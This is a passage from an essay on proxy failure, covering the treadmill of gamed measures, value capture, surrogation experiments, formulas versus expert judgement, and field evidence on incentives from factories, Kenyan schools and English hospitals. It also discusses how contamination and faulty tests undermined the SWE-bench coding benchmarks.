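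In the example with income, health and rivers, suppose the features start at 4, 3 and 2.58, which uses all 30 units of resources and gives a true utility of 9.58. Income takes the most resources to raise by another unit and clean rivers take the fewest, so the first proxy is income plus rivers, with health fixed. Maximising it brings both to 3.46 and true utility to 9.92. Health now takes the fewest resources to raise, so the next proxy is health plus income, with rivers fixed. Maximising that brings both to 3.25 and true utility to 9.96, close to the maximum of 9.97. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under Compactness, this process converges on the best feasible state.

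Neth thinks the rule assumes too much. The evaluator has to be able to measure every feature, because any of them may become the most or least sensitive at some point. She also has to measure true utility to work out the sensitivities. But people use proxies because they can't take these measurements. She must also hold the other features constant, which is difficult if she can't observe them. And the proof depends on Compactness, which excludes every target with a worst possible value.

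He still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. An office that replaces its reading test when teachers start to drill pupils for it may do better than one that keeps the old test, even if it doesn't know the sensitivity of every part of schooling. Without that knowledge, though, it has no proof that it will reach the best state.

### The proxy treadmill

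John and colleagues doubt that replacing proxies ever solves the problem. They describe a *proxy treadmill*, in which people find an easy way to raise a measure, the evaluator changes the measure, and people then find a way around the new one.

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in the city by paying for each dead one. Catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the sewers didn't seem to have fewer rats. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying one cent per tail instead. People soon saw live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps released to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before.

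John and colleagues explain this by sorting people's actions into three kinds. Some serve the goal but not the proxy, some serve both, and some raise only the proxy. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage actions that serve both, but it also encourages those that raise only the proxy, which are often easier. In a complicated setting there are more such actions to find, and higher stakes give people more reason to look for them. Replacing the proxy changes which actions raise it, so people start looking again.

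Pursuing an indicator too hard is likely to make it unstable, raise the scores required, and multiply the rules. For example, as school grades rose, universities began to look at applicants' activities outside class. This can happen without deliberate cheating. In early pregnancy, primate mothers once relied on one of their own hormones as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, and mothers evolved to require more of it.

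The treadmill can also make it hard for an organisation to reduce the pressure alone. Princeton University tried to stop its grades from rising, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary published with the article, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reply that a diverse and changing pool of agents can reduce the problem. In schooling, that might mean keeping many kinds of school and letting new ones open, so that a trick that suits one kind doesn't spread to all of them. This only helps if some schools can survive without the trick. If the town closes every school with a low average mark, the remaining schools will soon look alike, so keeping them diverse requires limiting the pressure to raise marks.

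John and colleagues also recognise limits to their argument. Some measures are hard to fake because the goal itself causes them, and others remain informative even as everyone's scores rise. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and have to change what it rewards. Replacing a measure can also be worthwhile even if people eventually learn to game the new one. If teachers take five years to learn how to drill pupils for a new test and the office can write another in one year, pupils may benefit for most of those five years.

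### A coding benchmark and its replacement

AI developers recently replaced a measure twice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI systems, each drawn from a real fault or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The system receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a change, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 to correct flaws in an earlier set from 2023. Expert engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

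OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the systems or in the test, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

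OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited, or about 82. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed.

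The audit also found that systems had been trained on some of the answers. The problems were public, and developers train on public code. Every system OpenAI examined, including those from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce an original solution or specific wording from some of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. A higher score could therefore mean that a system had been trained on more of the answers.

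OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated process, with a researcher making the final decisions, flagged 200 problems as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. The company estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time, some tests were also so lenient that they accepted incomplete solutions.

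This only partly fits the treadmill. The unfair tests were there from the start, so they are ordinary measurement errors, not a result of pursuing the score. The exposure to answers is closer to what John and colleagues describe, though it can happen without anyone intending to raise a score. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people judge them. But it published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

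The case also shows that it can take a lot of work to find out that a measure has stopped working. Engineers can check the target here fairly easily, by reading a program and deciding whether it does what the description asked. Even so, OpenAI needed several reviewers for each problem, and an earlier round of review, with three experts per problem, had missed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. It would be harder for a town to check whether its reading test still measures reading.

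### What restraint costs

Limiting how hard a proxy is pursued is a mistake when the proxy's errors are harmless. In the earlier example, schools' marks contained ordinary, independent noise, and true quality averaged 60 points. Schools in the top hundredth by mark average about 77 points of true quality, while those in the top tenth average about 71. A town that picks at random from the top tenth, to be safe, gives up about six points of quality on average and avoids no harm, because with errors of this kind a higher mark always predicts higher true quality.

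Restraint also has a greater downside when things are bad to begin with. In a school whose pupils can't read, a weak bonus or an early stop would mostly preserve the poor situation. Quantilizers have a related weakness. They select only from plans that the trusted source might have produced, so if every ordinary plan leaves the pupils unable to read, the selected plan will too.

People may also overlook the harm done by a weak incentive, because nobody can identify the pupils who would have learned to read under a stronger one, whereas parents notice when a school drops history. An office that fears blame may therefore make the incentive too weak. It can reduce this risk by first trying a stronger incentive in a few schools and checking more than the marks, provided that any harm would appear soon enough for the office to end the trial.

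## The case for judgement over indicators

Weak bonuses and early stopping only work if somebody still cares about the target. In Neth's version of early stopping, the evaluator has to notice that things are getting worse, and people who put judgement above indicators doubt that she will keep noticing. They argue that much of what matters in a school or hospital is local and partly *tacit*, meaning that staff recognise it but can't fully put it into words. They also think that indicators gradually change what people care about, as well as what they do. Most of them would keep indicators as evidence but let someone who knows the school or hospital overrule them.

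If they are right about what people come to care about, the earlier calculation overstated the benefit of a teacher's bonus. The net value of her work rose from 4.00 to 4.17, but only on the assumption that she would always want to do 2 units of untested work for its own sake. If a few years of working for the bonus reduce that to 1.8, the net value drops to 3.97, and the town would have done better to pay a fixed wage. Ending the bonus at that point lowers the value further, to 3.80, where it stays until she recovers her old interest.

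### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners on a European holiday because they hadn't reached the daily step goals on their fitness trackers. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a clear number only for steps.

*Value capture* happens when people with rich or still developing values encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. People can use an indicator without this happening. A walker who counts steps to get fit, and asks herself every few months whether she feels any better, still decides for herself how much the step count matters.

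People can also keep describing their values the same way while changing how they apply them. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. An academic may say throughout his career that he wants truth and understanding, yet come to judge each article he writes by its citations. A survey of what academics value wouldn't detect the change.

The argument that this does harm has four steps:

1. People's lives go better when their values suit their character and circumstances.
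2. They find such values by trying some out, noticing how life goes, and adjusting them.
3. Large institutions need measures that mean the same everywhere, so they can't let each user adjust them.
4. Someone who adopts an institution's measure as her own value therefore gives up the adjusting, and will probably have a value that suits her less well.

For the second step, Nguyen relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value from experience, with interest and boredom as evidence. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them delicately, and began to enjoy himself.

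The third step draws on the historian Theodore Porter. English officials once measured land in hides, each the area needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so a king who gave each soldier one hide treated them roughly equally. But only local people could say how large a hide was in a given place. Central governments prefer acres because a distant official can check them, even though some acres, such as those of marsh, may feed nobody.

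This argument also applies to proposals for a better measure. Simple, fixed and comparable measures are useful to a ministry, but those same qualities make them poor personal aims. Adding health and schooling to GDP may give the ministry a better index, but people who adopted that index as their idea of a good life still couldn't adjust it.

Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Many people buy a tracker because they want the numbers to motivate them. He recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some aims by a shared, precise standard and others by standards set locally. A national target suits vaccination rates but not musical taste. The education office could apply this by setting a national floor for reading and leaving each school to decide what else it wants to do well.

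The argument is weaker for public services than for hobbies. A climber can take boredom as a sign that a goal doesn't suit her, but a teacher may be bored only because drilling fractions is dull, even if the pupils need it. Teachers who revise their idea of good teaching until they enjoy the work may move it away from what helps the children. For the second step to work in a school, teachers would need evidence of how pupils' lives go, and much of that evidence comes too late.

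### Evidence that it happens

Nguyen takes his main case from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking them, schools pursued different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities. Applicants had to work out which mission they wanted. After the rankings appeared, most schools dropped their missions to protect their rank, which depended heavily on the grades and test scores of incoming students.

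The schools may simply have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Employers look at rankings too, so ambitious students have a reason to consider them. Espeland and Sauder nevertheless concluded from online discussions that most applicants cared about rank directly. People who post in such discussions may be unusually concerned with rankings, so the proportion is uncertain.

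The Human Development Index came with weaker incentives. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen also cites, its makers published it with a long report and a clear warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became eager to rise in the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the good publicity, without changing their view of what development was.

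Nguyen returned to the subject in *The Score*, a book for general readers published in January 2026. It opens with his own career, according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*. Nobody told him to care about philosophy's rankings, but he began to assume that success meant climbing them, and he grew so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession. A review quoted on the publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *The Score*, describes the book's central puzzle as why scores are liberating in games and deadening in institutions. Part of the answer may be that players can forget the score when the game is over, while scholars are still judged by their citation counts when they change jobs.

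### Muller on metrics in organisations

The historian Jerry Muller focuses more on how organisations work than on personal values. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), he criticises what he calls "metric fixation", the belief that standardised numbers can and should replace judgement based on experience, that publishing the numbers makes an organisation accountable, and that the best way to motivate people is to tie their pay or reputation to those numbers.

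One of his examples is drug policing. *Surrogation*, an essay by The Inexact Sciences on measures that replace what they represent, quotes his remark that commanders and politicians gave every arrest the same value. Officers could therefore improve their figures by arresting many street dealers, who were soon replaced, instead of spending months on one supplier. The officers with the best figures did little to reduce drug sales. No officer had to falsify anything, and a commander who knew the neighbourhood could have said which arrests mattered.

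Muller adds harms that don't show up in any indicator. Staff spend time compiling figures, avoid risky projects that might lower them, and have less reason to help colleagues they compete with. He also thinks that rewards can weaken the professional pride that made people do unmeasured work. The lower figure of 1.8 in the bonus example represents this effect.

He approves of measurement when practitioners help to design it and use it to improve their own work. In one study, for example, intensive care units in Michigan adopted simple hygiene practices and reported infection rates back to their staff. Within three months, the median rate of bloodstream infections from catheters fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of use to zero. The study had no comparison group, and the hygiene practices may have contributed more to the fall than the staff's use of the figures. But it does show that doctors and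 nurses can work closely with a number without neglecting their patients.

Muller's book is mainly a collection of cases, and he chose many of them because something had gone wrong. They show how relying on metrics can do harm, but not how often it does.

### The McNamara fallacy

In 1972 the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which people come to ignore what they can't measure. First they measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine in itself. Second, they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that what they can't easily measure isn't important, and fourth, that it doesn't exist. Writers named this the *McNamara fallacy* after Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, who was known for managing by statistics.

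The steps in Yankelovich's sequence don't follow from one another. Someone can leave beauty out of an index because she has no data on it and still believe that it matters. The sequence describes how a practical shortcut can turn into a false belief, and it needs evidence that people move from one step to the next.

The usual evidence is the body count in Vietnam. American commanders there wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so they measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 per cent considered the body count a valid measure of progress, and about six in ten said that units often inflated it.

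The evidence that McNamara himself took all four steps is weaker. In a popular story that goes back to the intelligence officer Edward Lansdale, Lansdale told McNamara that his list of indicators left out the feelings of the Vietnamese people, and McNamara pencilled them in and later erased them. But McNamara's analysts at the Pentagon questioned the body counts during the war, and by 1967 he was telling President Johnson that sending many more troops wouldn't win it. He is unlikely to have reached that conclusion if he thought that only what could be counted existed.

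In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis writes that the army in Vietnam collected huge amounts of data on many indicators without a clear idea of which ones showed progress. This makes Vietnam a poor example of a single misleading proxy but a better argument for judgement, since adding indicators didn't show commanders how the war was going. Kinnard's survey of generals complicates that argument. If most of them distrusted the body count, their judgement was sound on that point, yet the reports kept going up the chain of command.

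The later war in Afghanistan shows more clearly what local knowledge adds. The Inexact Sciences quotes David Kilcullen, an Australian counterinsurgency expert, on measuring progress there. Violence was high in contested districts and low in those that either the government or the enemy controlled. A low figure indicated that somebody was in charge but not who, whereas the people who lived there knew who it was.

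### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have looked in experiments for surrogation, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named in *Lost in Translation*. Suppose a firm uses a survey to measure customer satisfaction. A manager who surrogates will prefer a plan that raises the survey score over one that would please customers more. The proposed explanation is that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing.

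In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the aim itself) was most common when pay depended on one measure of an aim, and less common when it depended on several. Participants might have favoured the measure only to raise their pay, while keeping the real aim in mind. The researchers therefore removed the incentive in one variation and made favouring the measure costly in another. Surrogation persisted in both, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

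Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, to act as managers and make decisions about a short business case. The study randomly assigned them either fixed pay or performance pay of up to $9 in total, and a case describing either a strict or a flexible organisation. People paid for performance surrogated significantly more, but the type of organisation made no significant difference.

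The experiment is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, because with about 40 people reading about each type of organisation, it would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Reading a paragraph about a flexible firm is also a poor substitute for years of working in one.

*Surrogation*, an accounting study, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as if it were the goal it stands for. Publishing a dashboard may therefore do harm even when nobody's pay depends on it.

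Researchers have also tested ways to reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less, but merely deliberating about it made no detectable difference. The study concludes that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong, because paying people on several measures also reduced it in the 2012 experiments. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that letting people explain their decisions in writing helps too.

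These results support parts of two rival positions. Supporters of dashboards recommend using several measures, while choosing the aim and giving reasons are forms of judgement. But all the experiments are short, so none can show how a measure affects a head teacher who has worked with it for ten years.

### Organising judgement

A town that wants to rely on judgement still has to decide whose judgement to trust and how to check it. Inspection is the most direct method. Inspectors can watch a history lesson, talk to pupils and notice that a school with good marks has frightened children. But officials often reduce the inspectors' account to a single indicator again. For years England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each state school a single overall grade, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". It stopped giving these grades in September 2024, after long criticism that they reduced a complex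 report to one or two words.

Peer reviewers, who work in the same field as the author, can recognise originality that a publication count misses, but they often disagree. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both had chosen at random, at the same acceptance rate, the figure would have been more than three-quarters. The committees therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but an author's result still depended heavily on which committee read the paper.

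Narrative reports keep details that a number loses. Nguyen points out that written comments on an essay can deal with clarity for one student and practical use for another, whereas a grade puts both on one scale. Employers and universities like grades because grades let them sort thousands of applicants in seconds. Reading a ten-minute report on each of 5,000 applicants would take over 800 hours, so judgement of this kind is often practical only for a shortlist.

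Consulting the people affected can give officials knowledge they don't have. Parents may know that a school has stopped going on trips, and pupils know which lessons have become test practice. The experiment on choosing a strategy suggests that it matters whether these people help to choose the aims or only comment on them. But taking part doesn't remove every problem. When Nguyen and his colleagues campaigned to protect the humanities at their university, they set their own targets, including 5 per cent more teaching posts. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years. He calls this *value swamping*, where people help to write the shared aims but lose whatever a large group can't easily communicate.

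An evaluator can also ask in advance what an indicator would miss. Before the education office adopts the average mark, it could ask teachers to imagine that marks have risen for five years while the schools have got worse, and to explain what happened. They might mention lost history lessons, or weak pupils who stayed at home on the day of the test. Inspectors would then know to check for these problems.

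The same questions are useful once an indicator is in place. An article from INFORMS (2025), a society for operations research, describes a money-transfer company where each team regularly brought a figure that looked good but might be misleading. Every two months, staff discussed odd data, doubtful definitions and growth that meant less than it seemed. They caught errors and changed the company's goals several times. This is one practitioner's account of their own company, but the method is easy to try.

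### Formulas often beat experts

About seventy years of research supports people who distrust judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would succeed. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on the criteria for inclusion. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

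Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the formula doesn't even need good weights. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the students a few years later. Adding up test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's previous college, with equal weights on a common scale, gave a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because it covers only students the committee admitted. Its ratings varied less among them than among all applicants, which tends to lower the correlation.

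The largest early survey, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas clearly did better than experts in 63 studies, about as well in 65, and clearly worse in 8. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that personal contact gives them tacit knowledge a formula lacks.

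Later studies reached similar conclusions. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining the same information about job applicants. When experts combined it in their heads, their ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 for a formula. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that using a statistical prediction to decide which defendants to release could cut missed court appearances by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people.

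Much of the experts' disadvantage comes from inconsistency. Suppose a formula that copies an inspector's usual weighting of the evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with later results. Her actual ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the formula, because she is sometimes tired or swayed by the last school she saw. If the rest of the variation in her ratings is random, their correlation with results is only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the formula predicts results better than she does.

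Her tacit knowledge would have to be in the part of her rating that the formula doesn't explain. For her to match the formula, that part would have to correlate at about 0.21 with later results, since 0.35 + √(1 − 0.7²) × 0.21 is about 0.5. This is possible, but she can't assume it just because she feels sure.

Meehl acknowledged that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If the formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg, nobody should trust the prediction. However, people overrule formulas too often, for reasons that seem as exceptional as a broken leg but have little predictive value.

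### When there is no agreed outcome to predict

Defenders of judgement reply that all these studies need an outcome that someone has already measured. Kuncel and his colleagues could compare experts with formulas because employers had recorded job performance. An education office that doesn't know how to measure good schooling has no such record to check inspectors' verdicts against. If it used later exam marks instead, a formula might well predict them better than the inspectors did, but the marks are only a proxy for good schooling.

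An expert may be pursuing goals other than the outcome being measured. Kleinberg and his colleagues call these "omitted payoffs". A judge who looks worse than a formula at preventing missed court dates may also be trying to prevent violence or treat racial groups fairly. The researchers checked several of these outcomes and found that a formula could still improve on the judges' decisions, so this defence of the judges fails in that case. But researchers can check only outcomes that somebody has recorded.

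The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants a formula to decide what good schooling is, but it doesn't show that inspectors judge good schooling well. Their moods and inconsistencies still affect their judgements when nobody measures the outcome, and without results to learn from, inspectors may never discover their mistakes. The Oregon case also shows that a formula can sometimes predict a considered judgement, since the formula there predicted the teachers' own later opinion of their students.

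Dawes thought that people are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining what they find. This suggests dividing the work so that inspectors and parents decide which features matter, inspectors rate each one, and a fixed rule combines the ratings. But the combined score would be a composite index, with the same difficulties as any other.

Judgement can also hide bias. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending American employers about 5,000 invented job applications with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.7 per cent of applicants with typically white names and 6.5 per cent of those with typically Black names. Few of those employers would have given race as their reason. A formula can be biased too, but anyone with access to it can change one input and see whether the answer changes. Detecting the bias in the employers' judgement took thousands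 of applications.

An office that relies on inspectors can reduce these risks by making them write down their reasons before they see a school's marks, and by letting the school reply. It can also send two teams to some schools without telling either what the other found. If the teams reach opposite verdicts on the same school in the same month, the office knows that at least one is wrong without having to measure good schooling, though teams that agree may still share a prejudice.

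## What field studies and trials show about the harm and its detection

The four positions disagree partly about facts. People who recommend weak bonuses expect workers to neglect whatever nobody pays for, and people who recommend stopping in time expect somebody to notice when things get worse. Economists and doctors have tested both expectations in factories, schools and hospitals. In the most informative studies, researchers used a comparison group and also measured something that didn't affect anybody's reward.

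### Output and defects in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested Holmström and Milgrom's model in five factories in Fujian, China. Between 2009 and 2012 they studied 126 workers who packed clocks, boxed alarm devices or did similar simple jobs. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected no more than 5 per cent of the goods and didn't record who had made them, so a careless worker ran almost no risk of being caught. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced each defect to a worker.

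After several hours of ordinary work, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped, usually on the next day. The bonus added about 40 per cent to base pay.

Output was 16.2 per cent higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter. By the researchers' main estimate, the defect rate was 72.4 per cent higher, but the increase was small in absolute terms. On average, workers made 1.2 per cent of possible mistakes in the round without a bonus and 1.6 per cent in the round with one. The main estimate uses logarithms, which exaggerate the difference between an hour with no defects and an hour with one, and about a quarter of the hours had none. Hong and colleagues say the result holds when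 they adjust for those hours differently.

If each item can have only one defect, a worker who makes 100 items an hour with the letter, 1.2 of them faulty, makes about 116 with the bonus, 1.9 of them faulty. The factory gets about 15 more good items an hour and less than one more bad one. The bonus therefore harms quality, the omitted feature, but it makes the target worse only if a faulty item costs the factory more than about twenty good ones are worth. That might be true of burglar alarms, but probably not of wall clocks. Hong and colleagues also found that output minus defects rose in every version of their analysis.

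The owner might still regret the bonus, because paying 40 per cent more for 16 per cent more output raises the labour cost of each item by about a fifth. The researchers didn't study whether the scheme was profitable.

Quality clearly fell only among workers on a fixed hourly wage. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised their output by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7 per cent more, and their defect rate didn't change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. In the model, a worker on a piece rate has neglected quality from the start and a further bonus changes little, so this result doesn't mean that piece rates protect quality. The factories had also chosen the base pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

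The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over the first day's level. The researchers found no accompanying increase in defects when they compared hours worked by the same person. These workers had some spare capacity, and mild encouragement was enough to get them to use it.

### Rewarded exams in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a scheme in western Kenya in which a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, chosen at random from a group of 100. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Schools won them for high or improved average marks on the government's district exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the charity gave every absent pupil a very low mark, which in most subjects was 15 out of 100, less than a pupil could expect from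 guessing.

In the second year, the prize schools scored 0.215 standard deviations higher than the other schools on the prize formula. About two-thirds of the increase came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. Pupils who sat it scored 38 on average across all subjects, while an absent pupil counted as about 13, a difference of 25 marks or about 2.06 standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added 0.07 × 2.06, or 0.144 standard deviations. Higher marks among those who sat the exam added about 0.08.

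The rule against keeping weak pupils at home worked, but it also gave teachers an easier way to win than teaching better. Using it wasn't necessarily gaming, since the district exams prepare pupils for the national exam that determines their secondary school.

The charity also set its own exam, which didn't affect the prizes. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored 0.017 standard deviations lower on it than pupils elsewhere, after adjustment for earlier scores. That is almost no difference, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11. On the rewarded exam, marks rose by 0.136. The difference between the two effects isn't statistically significant, so the exam results alone don't prove that the gains were limited to what the charity rewarded.

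Pupils in schools with prizes for exam results improved more on multiple-choice questions, the format of the rewarded exam, than on questions that required written answers. They were as likely as other pupils to drop out. Their teachers were absent about as often as before, roughly one day in five, and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The year after the prizes ended, the difference between these schools and others in scores on the prize formula had disappeared.

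The scheme seems to have done little for general learning, but there is no clear sign that it did harm. One reason may be that teachers usually hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. If the extra sessions were held then, they took no time from history or science. The models of scarce resources assume that the measured and unmeasured parts compete, but here they may not have competed much.

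### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English health service put more pressure on its managers than either of these schemes put on workers. From 2001 the Department of Health rated each hospital trust, and later each ambulance trust, from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. It published the ratings, and managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

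The official figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but before the star ratings some managed only 40 per cent. By the end of the first year in which this target counted towards the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

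Waits for planned treatment also fell. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from the health economics institute OHE, reports that the government reduced the maximum wait from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005. In March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting for more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) used Scotland as a comparison group for England, and OHE describes it as showing that the policy shortened waits.

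Bevan and Hood collected evidence that part of the reported improvement was false. An inspectorate found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to just under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, but the hospitals had a reason to report shorter times.

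Gaming can also damage care. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The hospital had moved resources from care that the target omitted to care that it measured, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

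In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined showed signs of gaming. Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine. But false records are unlikely to explain all of it. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three, although they found errors at 19.

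These cases show that the targets harmed some patients, but not that they harmed patients overall. Thousands of people had their operations months earlier, and some of them would otherwise have got worse while they waited. To weigh the harm against the benefit, researchers need to compare patients in England whom no target covered with similar patients in Scotland. If the English patients' health got worse while the Scottish patients did as well as before, the targets are a likely cause. Propper and colleagues start from the idea that targets may work where people largely agree that performance has to improve. Waits of more than a year are a good example, because reducing them is worth a fair amount of sacrifice elsewhere in a hospital.

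### What separates harmful cases from harmless ones

| Setting | What people were rewarded for | Change | What they weren't rewarded for | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | Output | 16.2% higher | Avoiding defects | Average defect rate of 1.6% instead of 1.2% |
| Kenyan schools | Score on the prize formula | 0.215 standard deviations higher | Marks on an unrewarded exam | No clear change |
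| English hospitals | Short waits in emergency departments | Waits over four hours fell from 23% to 5.3% | Follow-up eye appointments at one hospital | 25 patients lost their vision |

Whether anyone can see the unrewarded work seems to matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality. A bonus for output raised production without any sign of worse quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew who they were, was as good as before. But they wrote slightly shorter reports to the authors, who didn't know their names.

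Employers can also make workers pay for their own mistakes. At a company that replaced car windscreens, workers on a piece rate had to refit any faulty windscreen at their own expense. This made them care about quality, although the piece rate counted only the number of windscreens they fitted.

Hong and colleagues therefore recommend that employers who can't reward every part of a job at least observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps publicise the results. This supports using dashboards, but someone has to think of the right indicator, and nobody in the eye clinic was tracking delayed follow-up appointments. Observation may also prevent neglect without improving performance, since Kenyan teachers were still absent one day in five while researchers recorded their attendance.

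The English star ratings are evidence against the idea that one better number would solve the problem. The stars combined many measures besides waiting times, yet Rowan and colleagues, cited by Bevan and Hood, found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care, so a three-star hospital could still contain a terrible service. This was the failure of only one index, and a better one might have included deaths adjusted for how ill the patients were. The government had promised to publish such figures for heart surgery but had trouble collecting the data.

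The evidence on weak incentives is mixed. The encouraging letter in the factories raised output without a detectable loss of quality, as supporters of weak incentives would predict. The ambulance services fit this view less well. For years they had a target but little pressure to meet it, and some still took longer than eight minutes to reach most of the people whose lives were in danger. Stronger pressure led to gaming, but it probably also made ambulances faster.

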